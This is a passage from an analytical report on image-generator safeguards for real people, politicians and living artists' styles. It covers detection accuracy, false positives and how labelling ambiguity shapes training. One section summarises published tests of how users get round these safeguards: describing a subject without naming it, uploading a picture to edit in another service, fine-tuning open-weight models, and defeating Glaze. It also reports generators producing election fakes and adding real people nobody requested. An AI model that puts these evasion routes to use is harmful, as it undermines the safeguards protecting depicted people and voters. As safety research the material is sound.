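| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

The other model, Flare, showed unsafe pictures for 1.41% of all prompts and 1.53% of those under "Other". Both models did better than Images 2.0 overall, but none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant.

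If every block was justified, Sunburst's safeguards stopped about 94% of the bad pictures under "Other", where OpenAI counts fakes of real people, compared with more than 99% of the sexual ones. This gap may not mean that fakes of real people are harder to catch, because "Other" also includes religious satire and deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards, and either could account for it. A sexual fake of a real actress could plausibly be counted in either the "Other" or the sexual category.

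Filters can't check the captions people later add to pictures, so OpenAI also marks its pictures to help others identify them. It attaches information about their origin using an industry standard called C2PA, and Images 2.5 adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks are more likely to help a newsroom that checks a suspicious photograph than a voter who scrolls past it.

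### Recognising a face

A service can block sexual pictures of real people without knowing who they are, but it has to identify the person to honour an opt-out or apply a consent test.

The usual method is to turn a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. The service keeps a reference list for each protected person and compares every new face with these lists. The references are biometric data, meaning body measurements that can identify someone. A person who opts out because they want to be left alone would have to let the company keep a record of their face. The company could make the record from published photographs instead, but then it would be collecting biometric data without asking. Sora's recordings gave OpenAI references only for people who had joined, not for the public figures it was trying to block.

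A general multimodal model can name some famous people without a separate set of references. OpenAI used GPT-4 this way in its DALL·E 3 tests. Like an image model, it has learned famous faces from its training data, so it is probably best at recognising the people image models draw best. It would be much less reliable for a town councillor. OpenAI's system card gives detailed results for the racy-picture classifier but no separate results for the public-figure classifier.

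Edits of uploaded photographs are easier to check because the service has the original and can detect that the subject is a real person without knowing their name. For Images 2.5, OpenAI analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt to look for malicious edits. Such checks would help protect private people like those Grok's users targeted.

Some rules also depend on the subject's age. In March 2025 OpenAI tested a classifier for uploaded pictures that distinguished photorealistic adults from photorealistic children. It recognised 97% of the children, but one in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else, and it recognised only 78% of the adults. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children. An output check for public figures under 18 would involve the same choice, and many young-looking adult singers would be misclassified as children.

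Look-alikes become a bigger problem as the list of protected people grows. Suppose a stranger's face has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly matching any one reference. With 100 people on the list, about one stranger in 1,000 would match somebody. With 10,000 people, almost one in ten would. The service could require a closer match, but it would then miss more pictures of protected people. It would do better to look only for people the prompt gives it some reason to expect.

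### Recognising a style

A style can't be checked against a reference as definite as a face. A company can collect Scheffler's pictures, but they differ from one another, and nothing in them marks where his style ends and ordinary picture-book illustration begins.

The nearest substitute is an average of the artist's work. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about 512,000 pictures labelled with artists, movements and media. Training made the model's features similar for pictures that shared a label and different for pictures that did not, so paintings of a dog and a cathedral by the same artist should have similar features. The researchers then averaged the features of each artist's paintings and measured how close a generated picture's features were to that average.

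The score does seem to measure imitation. When the researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to imitate 96 artists, the imitations of Greg Rutkowski scored low and looked little like his work. The researchers learned afterwards that the developer had reportedly left his pictures out of the training data. They suggest that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. They chose these thresholds by looking through the pictures, not by measuring error rates, and the wide range between them is inconclusive.

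Identifying the artist is harder. In a collection of 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists, the model's closest match to a given work was by the same artist 64.6% of the time. That is far better than chance (0.09%), but still wrong more than a third of the time. Many of the mistakes were reasonable. The model confused Claude Monet with Gustave Loiseau and Alfred Sisley, fellow impressionists who also painted many landscapes, and Picasso with his fellow cubist Georges Braque. In a small survey, people without training did worse than all but one of the models, so hiring ordinary reviewers would not solve the problem.

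Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, built the largest test on AI-made pictures. They collected 1.95 million pictures made from prompts naming any of 110 artists, and tested whether software could tell from the picture alone which name the prompt contained. They varied four things:

- whether the software had trained on pictures imitating that artist
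- whether the prompt was simple ("a picture of the ocean in the style of...") or a longer one adapted from a real user's
- which image model made the picture
- whether the prompt named one, two or three artists

The table gives the accuracy of the best method in each case for prompts that named one artist.

| Image model | Familiar artists, simple prompts | Familiar artists, complex prompts | New artists, simple prompts | New artists, complex prompts |
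|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 76.4% | 40.7% | 84.6% | 57.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 65.2% | 40.5% | 66.3% | 43.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 41.9% | 12.9% | 35.3% | 14.9% |
| Midjourney | not tested | 57.6% | not tested | 42.8% |

The new artists look easier in some rows only because the software usually had to choose among 10 of them, compared with 100 familiar artists. For Midjourney, it chose among 34 familiar artists or 96 new ones. Prompts that named several artists were the hardest. Training on pictures from one image model didn't help with pictures from another, so a company would probably have to retrain its detector whenever it released a new image model.

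These results are less discouraging for an image service than they seem. The service has the prompt, so it never needs to guess whether the user typed "Axel Scheffler". If a long prompt names Scheffler but the picture looks nothing like his work, it does no harm for a detector to miss him. An output check does need to catch close imitations from prompts that don't name the artist, and Su and colleagues did not test that case.

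The researchers did test the simpler question of whether the prompt had named any artist at all. The best methods were right 92.5% of the time for simple prompts and 70.7% for complex ones, where guessing would be right half the time. This isn't quite a test for a living-artist rule either, because many of the artists died long ago.

A reasoning monitor might do better by drawing on general knowledge of art. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested six fairly small multimodal models on almost 40,000 paintings by 128 artists. They asked each model whether a picture was a real painting by a named artist, once with the right name and once with a wrong one. GPT-4.1-mini nearly always answered no, while Pixtral-12B usually answered yes. None of the six accepted the *Mona Lisa* as a real Leonardo, and the two best models were right a little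 over 70% of the time on each question.

Fu and colleagues also showed the models AI imitations. The models accepted Stable Diffusion's pictures as genuine more often when the question named the artist being imitated than when it named another artist, so they detected something about style. But their task was to judge authenticity, and a model can correctly reject a fake Van Gogh without detecting how closely it copies Van Gogh's style. Today's monitors are probably much better than these models at both judging authenticity and recognizing copied styles, though OpenAI's 2026 system cards report no results for styles.

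### Why a good detector would still block mostly innocent pictures

Suppose a company builds a style detector that is right 95% of the time, both for pictures that imitate a living artist and for pictures that don't. Suppose also that 1% of the pictures on its service are imitations. Both numbers are assumptions, and the first is generous given the results above. Out of 100,000 pictures:

- 1,000 imitate a living artist, and the detector catches 950 of them.
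- 99,000 do not, and the detector wrongly flags 4,950 of them.

The detector flags 5,900 pictures, of which only 950, or 16%, are imitations, so five out of six blocked users have done nothing wrong. Innocent pictures are so much more common than imitations that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. For half of the flagged pictures to be imitations, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 1% of innocent pictures while still catching 95% of imitations. A detector that was right only 70% of the time would be useless, since 98% of the pictures it flagged would be innocent.

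The result depends heavily on the 1% share of imitations. In a sample of 10,000 older prompts from Midjourney users, Su and colleagues found that about a quarter named at least one artist, living or dead. If 10% of a service's pictures imitated living artists, 68% of the pictures flagged by the 95% detector would be imitations. An art site could therefore get some use out of a detector that would be useless in a general chatbot.

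A general service could make a larger share of its flags correct by running the detector only after something else has raised suspicion, such as a prompt that mentions "the man who drew the Gruffalo". If half of the pictures it checked were imitations, 95% of the flags would be correct. But the detector would then miss imitations from prompts that gave no hint, and catching those was the best reason for checking the finished picture.

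A service could also look at many pictures together, as Moayeri and colleagues' software did. It could review an account that had produced 200 Scheffler-like foxes and leave alone the parent who made one.

### Look-alikes and discarded pictures

The detector's mistakes would fall mostly on people whose pictures happen to resemble a protected artist's, not on users at random as the base-rate example assumes. An illustrator who trained alongside Scheffler might be refused help with her own rounded animals. Someone who asked for the style of Turner, who died in 1851, might be blocked for imitating Rutkowski, whose style Sag compared with Turner's. A detector that protected Hayao Miyazaki would probably block the Studio Ghibli pictures that OpenAI decided to allow.

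A company can reduce these errors by requiring a very close match, but then the detector will catch little except near-copies of existing pictures. Blocking only near-copies might be a sensible rule, and copyright law would give it some support, but it would be much narrower than a rule covering living artists' styles.

Wrongly blocking a finished picture is also more frustrating than refusing a request. Someone refused for typing Scheffler's name can remove it, but someone who asked for "a friendly fox in ink and watercolour" has nothing obvious to change. They have also waited for the picture, and the company has paid to make it. In the Images 2.0 test, running the prompt check first would have stopped 529 of the 685 bad instant-mode pictures before the model drew them, leaving the image check to discard 129. In thinking mode, the prompt check would have stopped only 222 of 464, and the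 image check would have discarded 184. Thinking-mode pictures probably also cost more to make, since the model reasons and can search the web before drawing.

The service can redraw a picture that fails the check. When DALL·E 3's classifier detected a racy picture, OpenAI sent the prompt back to the image model with a special flag, and the classifier then steered the new picture away from whatever had triggered it. A company could try the same with a fox that came out too close to Scheffler's. The model would have to draw a second picture, but the user would still get a fox and would lose very little, since they never asked for Scheffler. Redrawing would work less well for someone who wanted Kim, since they would get a man who looked slightly less like him.

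When a detector flags a picture for imitating an artist's style, the generator should probably redraw it or add a note, and block only near-copies. If the flag is mistaken, a redraw delays an innocent user by a few seconds, while a block leaves them without the picture. It makes sense to block sexual pictures of real people even when the detector's confidence is fairly low, because a missed picture can do serious harm and few people have a good reason to want one.

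## How easily the rules are got round

If an image generator refuses to draw a fox in the style of Axel Scheffler, the user can describe his style without naming him, upload one of his drawings, switch to another company's service or run an open-weight model at home. Researchers have measured how often some of these workarounds succeed, but mostly for famous characters and real people. There is less evidence on living artists' styles, and it is less direct.

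### What happens when people type a name

Sony AI ran the broadest test. In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues gave 14 image models the same 1,809 prompts and counted how often each model refused and how often it drew something recognisable (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). Eleven of the models were commercial services, and the other three were open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves.

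The prompts covered 201 subjects: celebrities, superheroes and villains, cartoon characters, video game characters and company logos. Each subject had three direct prompts and six indirect ones. A language model, instructed to leave out the subject's name, wrote the indirect prompts as descriptions or lists of keywords. Another model judged whether each picture contained a recognisable person, character or logo. The table combines the results for direct and indirect prompts.

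| Model | Refused | Recognisable content shown |
|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 44% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% |
| Three services from Stability AI | 1% | 38% to 42% |
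| Three open-weight models | 0% | 34% to 44% |

Averaged over all 14 models, about 50% of direct prompts produced something recognisable. Most of these pictures didn't require getting round a rule, because most of the models rarely refused a name. Only the two Amazon models and Runway's refused often, refusing about 80% of direct prompts. Most of the prompts they accepted were for logos, and they refused nearly every direct prompt for a person or character.

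Earlier research found that people could get past Stable Diffusion's safety filter by surrounding a forbidden request with extra detail. When Hoag and colleagues tried this on the strict services, adding descriptions of up to 60 words to two of the three direct prompts for each subject, the refusal rate did not fall.

DALL·E 3 was unusual in that it refused only 11% of prompts yet showed recognisable content for 18%, less than half the rate of GPT Image 1. Prompt rewriting probably explains much of this. OpenAI's API removed names from prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3, and He and colleagues found that rewriting alone roughly halved the number of characters generated. Counting refusals therefore understates how much a service like DALL·E 3 restricts.

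These tests also used the models' developer interfaces. A company can filter its consumer product more strictly, as OpenAI seems to have done with DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. GPT Image 1 is also no longer OpenAI's current model.

### Describing the subject instead

On average, 27% to 28% of indirect prompts produced a recognisable image, and the services refused only 7% to 8%. A description can identify a character without the name, as a tiara and a golden lasso do for Wonder Woman. At Runway, where a superhero's name almost always led to a refusal, the longer descriptions still produced a recognisable superhero 43% of the time.

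Descriptions and keyword lists produced a recognisable celebrity for only 7% to 8% of prompts, compared with 47% to 48% for superheroes. The models refused just 4% to 6% of these celebrity prompts, so refusals don't explain the difference. Across direct and indirect prompts together, celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of any category but the lowest rate of recognisable pictures.

Hoag and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the descriptions were too generic. Daniel Craig's mentioned a lean build, dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which fits many actors. The second is that developers may have made their models worse at drawing celebrities by leaving those people out of the training pictures, training the models to forget their faces, or altering faces in the output.

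The results for the open-weight models favour the first explanation, that the descriptions were too vague. Two of these models, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Sigma, had no filters and still drew a recognisable celebrity from a description only 1% to 4% of the time. Their developers could have removed celebrities from the training data, but vague descriptions are the simpler explanation. If that is right, the low rate is weak evidence of how often better descriptions would work.

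Newer models may also be better at producing recognisable celebrities from indirect prompts. GPT Image 1 did so for 10% to 16% of the prompts, depending on their type, and DALL·E 3 for 2%. But OpenAI had stopped trying to block adult public figures by the time it released GPT Image 1, so this policy change could account for some of the increase.

A low success rate is also less reassuring when attempts are free. If each description had an independent 8% chance of working, a user who tried 20 would have an 81% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since some faces are much easier to describe than others, but a user who keeps trying will still have a better than 8% chance of succeeding at least once.

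Politicians may be easier to describe than actors, because a description can include their office and party as well as their appearance. Hoag and colleagues chose their celebrities from actors, musicians, entrepreneurs and artists, and do not mention politicians. In 2024 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had obtained deceptive pictures of US presidential candidates, including Joe Biden, by describing the candidates instead of naming them.

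### How far to trust Sony's figures

The detector that judged the pictures was mediocre. Its F1 score was 0.71 on a separate set of 14,809 pictures that people had labelled. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector that found 80% of the recognisable pictures, and was right about 64% of the ones it flagged, would score 0.71. Sony's detector tended to flag famous people and characters who weren't there, so the true rates could be somewhat lower than the published ones. It was probably also better at detecting the most famous subjects. Comparisons between services should be more reliable than any single percentage, because the same detector checked them all.

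The refusal rates also have problems. At most, the services reported that they had blocked the content, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a blocklist, a prompt classifier or an output classifier was responsible. Google's Nano Banana didn't report even that, and the researchers had to count its "unknown" errors as refusals. The prompts also labelled their subjects, for example as a "real-life celebrity", which may have made them easier to detect than ordinary requests.

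The benchmark's main limitation for a living-artist rule is that it didn't test styles. Some artists have a look that a sentence can capture and others do not, so a style might fall anywhere between Wonder Woman and Daniel Craig.

It is also unclear what would count as getting round a living-artist rule. Someone who describes Scheffler's rounded animals without naming him is doing what DALL·E 3's instructions required the chat model to do for users, and what a helpful refusal would suggest. The user has complied if the company objects only to using the name, but if it objects to the imitation, it has recommended a way to evade its own rule.

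### Misleading pictures of politicians

To test whether image tools could be used to deceive voters, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024) tried 40 prompts on four of them before the 2024 US election. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases.

Later results are no better. NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false claims online, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro soon after its release in November 2025. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) describes how analysts turned each of 30 false claims that had recently spread online into a short prompt. The model illustrated all 30 at the first attempt, including all nine that involved public figures. One picture showed the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., at a podium making an announcement he never made.

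Google had no stated public-figure rule for this model, so the analysts had none to get round. Google's general policy does forbid users to mislead people, but the model drew the pictures anyway and sometimes added details the analysts hadn't requested. When they asked for a fake news broadcast, for example, it included a real presenter they hadn't mentioned.

AFP's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (2026) reports a similar test, in which NewsGuard asked three leading generators to show the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with five politicians. NewsGuard concluded that AI tools could easily make convincing fakes.

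The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested several services between February and August 2026 and again in October. It focused mostly on fake evidence of election fraud, such as ballot tampering and forged government memos, and less on pictures of particular politicians. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool tested produced some convincing fakes. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, says the tools often added government seals and real officials without being told to.

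The Brennan Center also found that a safeguard in one part of a product may be missing from another. ChatGPT's slower, more deliberate version labeled a fake Homeland Security memo as fictional and wouldn't remove the label. The faster version removed it on request. By October OpenAI had closed this gap, and ChatGPT answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Other companies had become less careful. Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April, and Gemini had stopped visibly watermarking its pictures. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that, of the six image generators tested in October, only one company's showed real safety improvements.

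Days later, NewsGuard reached a much less favourable conclusion about OpenAI, reporting in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that the company's new generator made pictures that spread false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that the generator also readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders.

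The two groups probably tested different things. A picture of someone stuffing a ballot box looks suspicious whoever is in it, so a monitor can be trained to block such scenes or turn them into cartoons. A picture of a candidate in an embarrassing situation is deceptive only if the situation never happened, and the monitor may not have that information. OpenAI allows ChatGPT to depict politicians, so ChatGPT can't refuse a request just because it names one.

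NewsGuard's 80% is also far higher than OpenAI's own figure. In a September test of one of its Images 2.5 models, OpenAI found that an unsafe picture would reach the user for 0.35% of political prompts. Both figures could be accurate if NewsGuard counted pictures that OpenAI's policy permits, or if OpenAI's test contained few prompts built on false news stories. NewsGuard's figure is more relevant to someone worried about deception, because a false story about a candidate misleads people whether or not the picture breaks OpenAI's policy.

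Some of these pictures circulate. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan* (2026), a fact-check from October, concerns a supposed photograph of the Israeli prime minister with a plan involving Spain. An online tool identified it as made with OpenAI's software. So at least some people who make political fakes use a mainstream service, although they could use an open-weight model with no filters.

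### Uploading a picture

A user who uploads a picture doesn't need to name or describe anybody, as the Grok episode showed. The picture supplies the face or the style, even if the model never learned it in training.

Uploads also let people get round one service's rules by editing its pictures in another. When the Brennan Center asked Runway's generator for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead of ballots. The testers uploaded this picture to Gemini, which changed the letters to ballots when asked. Runway's substitution was a reasonable attempt at a harmless version, but it gave the testers most of the fake. Ahmed suggests that an outright refusal may sometimes be better, and that seems right for realistic fakes.

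Someone could get round the rules on artists' styles by uploading a few pages of *The Gruffalo* and asking for a fox to match. A good monitor might recognise such a famous book, but would be much less likely to recognise drawings by an obscure illustrator. It also can't tell whether the person uploading them is the illustrator. Joe Dworetzky was entitled to upload his own cartoons, but a stranger with the same samples could presumably have got the same results.

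### Training a model on one artist

The most thorough way to escape a service's rules is not to use a service. In Sony's test the three open-weight models refused nothing.

Users can also fine-tune such a model on a single artist's work. A popular shortcut called *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. Suppose one layer of the model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, or a million in all. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two thin grids, for example one of 1,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 1,000, which together contain only 16,000 numbers. The resulting file is small enough to share easily, and anyone with the same base model can use it.

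One person can therefore do the work once for thousands of others, who need no skill beyond loading a file. A living-artist rule at OpenAI or Google doesn't affect them. The website that hosts the files could refuse any made to imitate a living artist, but like everyone else, it would have trouble recognising those that don't name the artist.

Sexual deepfakes of politicians show how much people can do outside the big services' control. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for deepfake pornography of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union. He found 138 women and nine men depicted in or associated with it, about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. Shultz says people often make this material with downloaded tools, and argues that removing pictures afterwards can't prevent harm that begins on somebody's own computer. Exposure was no lower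 in countries with laws against deepfakes.

### Erasing a name from the model

Developers could try to deal with this through *concept erasure*, which means training the model further before they publish it so that a name no longer produces the associated face or style. One method teaches the model to respond to "Axel Scheffler" as if the name were also in a negative prompt, so that it pushes the picture away from his look. Unlike a real negative prompt, this change is stored in the model's parameters, so it is copied along with the model.

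Erasing an artist's style is hard because the model links it to more than the artist's name. Axel Scheffler's style, for example, is also linked to the Gruffalo, picture books and words like "rounded", and a user can approach it through any of these. Erasing those links would damage the model's drawings of ordinary friendly animals. It might also affect other illustrators whose work resembles Scheffler's and who may not want their names to stop working in prompts.

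Developers can leave an artist's pictures out of the training data, which seems to have worked for Greg Rutkowski in Stable Diffusion 2.1. But fine-tuning can add a missing style later. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024), researchers fine-tuned the same model on 18 pictures each by ten artists. Five were contemporary artists who were unlikely to feature much in its training data. The imitations were still successful when the pictures had not been altered to prevent style imitation.

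### Glaze and why it failed

Artists can also try to protect their pictures before posting them online. Glaze, a tool built by Shan and colleagues, makes small changes that people hardly notice but that alter how an image model converts a picture into numbers. The numbers for a Scheffler drawing might then resemble those for a picture in a quite different style, so anyone who fine-tunes a model on the drawing should get poor imitations. By 2024 people had downloaded tools of this kind more than a million times.

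Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They protected each artist's pictures, then tried to imitate the artist from the protected versions, using four methods built mostly from existing image-processing tools. Online workers compared the results with imitations made from unprotected pictures, judging quality and style.

All three tools failed to protect artists' work from imitation. The better methods of getting round them produced imitations as good as those made from unprotected work. Even before anyone tried to defeat it, Glaze performed much worse than its developers had claimed, simply because the researchers used a different standard training program. An imitator could therefore overcome some of the protection without knowing it was there.

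The workers weren't artists, and a professional illustrator might have noticed flaws they missed. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people are the potential customers, so an imitation that satisfies them can still cost an artist money. The researchers had tried to recruit artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools they relied on.

The developers of Glaze responded with version 2.1, which protects against the study's attacks. The researchers had found other updates to Glaze and Mist about as ineffective as the originals, and they doubt that any update can solve the underlying problem. An artist has to protect a picture before posting it and can't change copies that others have downloaded, while an imitator can wait for a better way to get round the protection. Even if Scheffler protected every new drawing with the latest version, his older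 ones would remain as vulnerable as before.

Hönig and colleagues also worry that these tools give artists a false sense of security. An artist who trusts Glaze may post work that they would otherwise have kept offline. It is safer for artists to assume that anything online can be imitated.

### Whether a leaky rule is worth having

One objection is that the rules are pointless, because anybody determined to imitate Scheffler or fake a photograph of Kim Jong-un can do it, possibly by switching to another website. The people who obey a refusal are disproportionately honest, such as the teacher preparing a lesson, so the rules seem to stop them instead of the forgers they are meant to stop.

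The other response is that a rule still stops most people even if determined users can get round it. Someone who types an artist's name to make a dragon look better will usually accept a dragon without it, and won't train a model to get round the refusal. A filter can also prevent accidents, such as when a request for an unnamed politician produces a picture of a real one.

The published studies test models on a fixed set of prompts and don't follow users after a refusal to see how many give up. The best evidence on casual use comes from Grok. People could already make sexual fakes with downloaded tools before December 2025, but when Grok let them do it with a single public reply, users produced millions of images within days. The extra effort of using downloaded tools had evidently been holding many of them back.

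A newer statistic adds less support for this than it appears to, because it may mostly repeat an older estimate. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that Grok accounted for 87% of the roughly 3.46 million AI-generated files connected with deepfake attacks in the first half of 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in January, and 3 million is 87% of 3.46 million.

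A rule that is easy to get round can still be useful, depending on who does the harm. Large numbers of casual users do much of the harm with sexual pictures, so a filter that stops only them is very valuable. In political deception, though, a single determined person can make a convincing fake that reaches millions. A ban on politicians' names would delay that person by a few minutes, but it would stop every cartoonist who used the service from depicting politicians.

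A living-artist rule that some users get round probably protects an artist's name better than their income. Suppose 1,000 people type Scheffler's name, and 950 of them settle for an ordinary fox when the service refuses. The rule has prevented 95% of the imitations, but if the other 50 people include the small publisher who would otherwise have hired him, it may not have saved him any commissions. It would still have kept 950 pictures from circulating with his name attached, and Sag thought that kind of circulation was the most real harm to Rutkowski.

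The rule also causes users little inconvenience if the service offers to describe the style instead, and a company can reasonably decline to sell imitations under an artist's name even when somebody else will. These reasons are enough to justify a minor restriction that people can get round, but not a strict output classifier for styles, which would block many innocent pictures while determined users could still make imitation Schefflers at home.

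## Whether the rules can be stated clearly enough to train

Even a minor restriction should work the same way for everyone. If ChatGPT refuses one parent's request for a fox in Axel Scheffler's style, it shouldn't draw the fox for the next parent who asks. This consistency requires both a capable model and a rule that policy staff, labellers and models all apply in the same way. A rule such as "No pictures in the style of a living artist" is hard to apply consistently, even though it sounds clear.

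The phrase "living artist" has no legal history to settle its meaning, unlike "substantially similar", which judges have long debated in copyright cases. OpenAI therefore has to work out the meaning itself. Its deputy general counsel announced the rule in June 2023, four months before DALL·E 3 came out, and said the company would adopt it "even though it's not legally necessary" (Law360, 2023).

### From policy text to behaviour

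The older way to turn a written rule into behaviour relies on labelled examples:

1. Policy staff write the rule, usually with notes on some hard cases.
2. People, or a model following the same notes, label thousands of requests or pictures as breaking the rule or not.
3. Engineers train a classifier to predict the labels, or train the chat model to refuse the requests that labellers marked as violations.
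4. They test the result on new examples, which somebody also has to label.

With a monitor that reads the policy directly, the company needs labels only for testing.

Suppose the labellers disagree about whether photographers are artists. Out of 100 very similar requests for living photographers' styles, they mark 60 as violations. The consequences depend on the method:

- A classifier learns to score all such requests at about 0.6. If the company refuses everything above 0.5, it refuses every photographer's style, and if it sets the cut-off at 0.7, it allows every one. Nobody made that decision on purpose.
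- A chat model trained to imitate sample answers learns to refuse about 60% of the time, so users get different results for the same request.
- A chat model trained with rewards tends to go all the way to one side. If it earns one point for each answer that matches the label, always refusing earns an average of 0.6 points, refusing 60% of the time at random earns 0.52, and never refusing earns 0.4. A narrow majority among the labellers turns into a firm rule.
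- A monitor that reads the policy settles on one interpretation, and the next version of the monitor may settle on another.

Leaving the word undefined also harms testing. If the test labels split 60 to 40 in the same way, a model that treats photographers consistently can't score above 60% on those cases. Engineers could spend weeks trying to improve the model when the problem is the missing definition.

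Careless labelling mistakes do much less damage than disagreements about what a rule means. If tired labellers get one request in twenty wrong at random, the errors mostly cancel out over thousands of examples. Disagreements about meaning remain because they affect the same kind of request every time.

### "Living", "artist" and "style"

"Living" is the easiest of the three words because whether an artist is alive is a matter of fact, although a list or a model can be out of date. The odd cases involve styles that other artists continue after the inventor dies. Albert Uderzo, who drew the Asterix comics, died in 2020, but Didier Conrad still draws new albums in much the same style. A user who asks for Uderzo's style therefore gets a picture that competes with Conrad's work.

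DALL·E 3's 2023 instructions avoided most of this by covering any artist whose latest work was made within the last 100 years. Hardly anyone could disagree about how to apply that rule. The cut-off also moves forward each year. Claude Monet died in December 1926 and painted until near the end, so the rule covered him in 2023 but would stop covering him about now. It would cover Picasso until the 2070s. The drawback is that the rule covers a great many dead artists, who can't lose commissions.

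"Artist" is harder to define. ChatGPT apparently counted the photographer Alex Webb as one when it refused a request for his style. It is less clear whether the film director Wes Anderson counts, because he creates his often-imitated symmetrical, pastel-coloured scenes with cinematographers and set designers. Fashion designers, architects and tattooists raise similar doubts. A parent might also upload a seven-year-old's drawing of a dragon and ask for a birthday card to match. The child is alive and has made a picture, but refusing would be unreasonable. Limiting the rule to professionals would solve that problem but leave out students who post their work online hoping to be hired.

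"Style" is the hardest term to define. Ortiz separated general approaches such as realism from the way one particular person works, but many requests fall between the two. Scheffler's style includes ink lines, watercolour textures and animals with big round eyes, but it is unclear how many of these a picture of a fox needs before it is in his style. The line is even harder to draw for Webb. A forum user suggested replacing his name with layered composition, dramatic light and deep shadows, which describe thousands of street photographs. If those features are Webb's style, the rule forbids a good part of street photography, and if they aren't, it is difficult to say what the rule protects.

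The wording also leaves unclear whether the rule applies to requests or to pictures. If it applies to requests, one that names Scheffler breaks the rule even if the result is an ordinary fox. If it applies to pictures, one that looks like Scheffler's work breaks the rule even if the user asked only for "a friendly fox". A labeller who sees only prompts would therefore often disagree with one who sees only pictures, even if both followed the text exactly.

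### Ten cases under three wordings

A company could instead write a rule about the resulting image, such as "no image a viewer would take for this artist's work". The table compares this with the living-artist rule and DALL·E 3's 100-year cut-off, under which the chat model replaced the artist's name with a description.

| Case | "A living artist" | Last work less than 100 years old | "A viewer would take it for this artist's work" |
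|---|---|---|---|
| A fox in the style of Axel Scheffler | Refuse | Replace the name | Block if the imitation is good |
| A "playful, rounded, textured" fox, with no name | Unclear | Allow | Block if it comes out very close |
| A street scene in the style of Alex Webb | Refuse, if photographers count | Replace the name | Probably allow |
| The style of a painter who died last year | Allow | Replace the name | Block if the imitation is good |
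| A cat in the style of Picasso | Allow | Replace the name | Block if the imitation is good |
| A Roman soldier in the style of Uderzo | Unclear | Replace the name | Block if the imitation is good |
| Scheffler asking for his own style | Refuse | Replace the name | Block if the imitation is good |
| An uploaded drawing with no name, and "draw a fox to match" | Unclear | Unclear | Block if one person seems to have drawn both |
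| A family portrait in Studio Ghibli's style | Allow, as OpenAI reads it | Replace the name | Unclear |
| A *New Yorker*-style cartoon that comes out with a real cartoonist's signature | Unclear | Unclear | Block |

The 100-year cut-off is the easiest of the three to train, because most of its answers depend on a name and a date. It is probably also the worst policy, since it keeps a teacher from getting a Picasso-style image without helping any living painter.

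The rule about viewers handles the uploaded drawing best, because the labeller can compare the new picture with the upload. In other cases, much of the difficulty now lies in deciding what "good" means. The rule also has no exception for dead artists, so it would block a convincing imitation of Van Gogh unless the company restored the word "living".

All three wordings give the wrong result when Scheffler himself makes the request. A viewer would take the fox for his work, and might be right if Scheffler made it with his own drawings and instructions. No definition of style can fix this, because the right answer depends on who is asking.

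The rule also has to specify who the viewer is. Someone who has never heard of an obscure illustrator can't mistake anything for her work, so a rule based on ordinary viewers would protect only famous artists. A rule based on experts on the artist's work would protect almost no one, because they would recognise nearly every imitation as a fake. As a middle option, a company could show labellers 20 of the illustrator's pictures and then the generated one, and ask whether the same person made them all. Labellers can do this task, and the company can measure how often they agree.

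There is little published evidence on how often two labellers would agree on whether a picture imitates a living artist. Neither He and colleagues' test on cartoon characters nor Somepalli and colleagues' small survey measured this. A company should measure it before training anything, because doing so takes a few days and shows whether different people understand the rule the same way.

### Studio Ghibli

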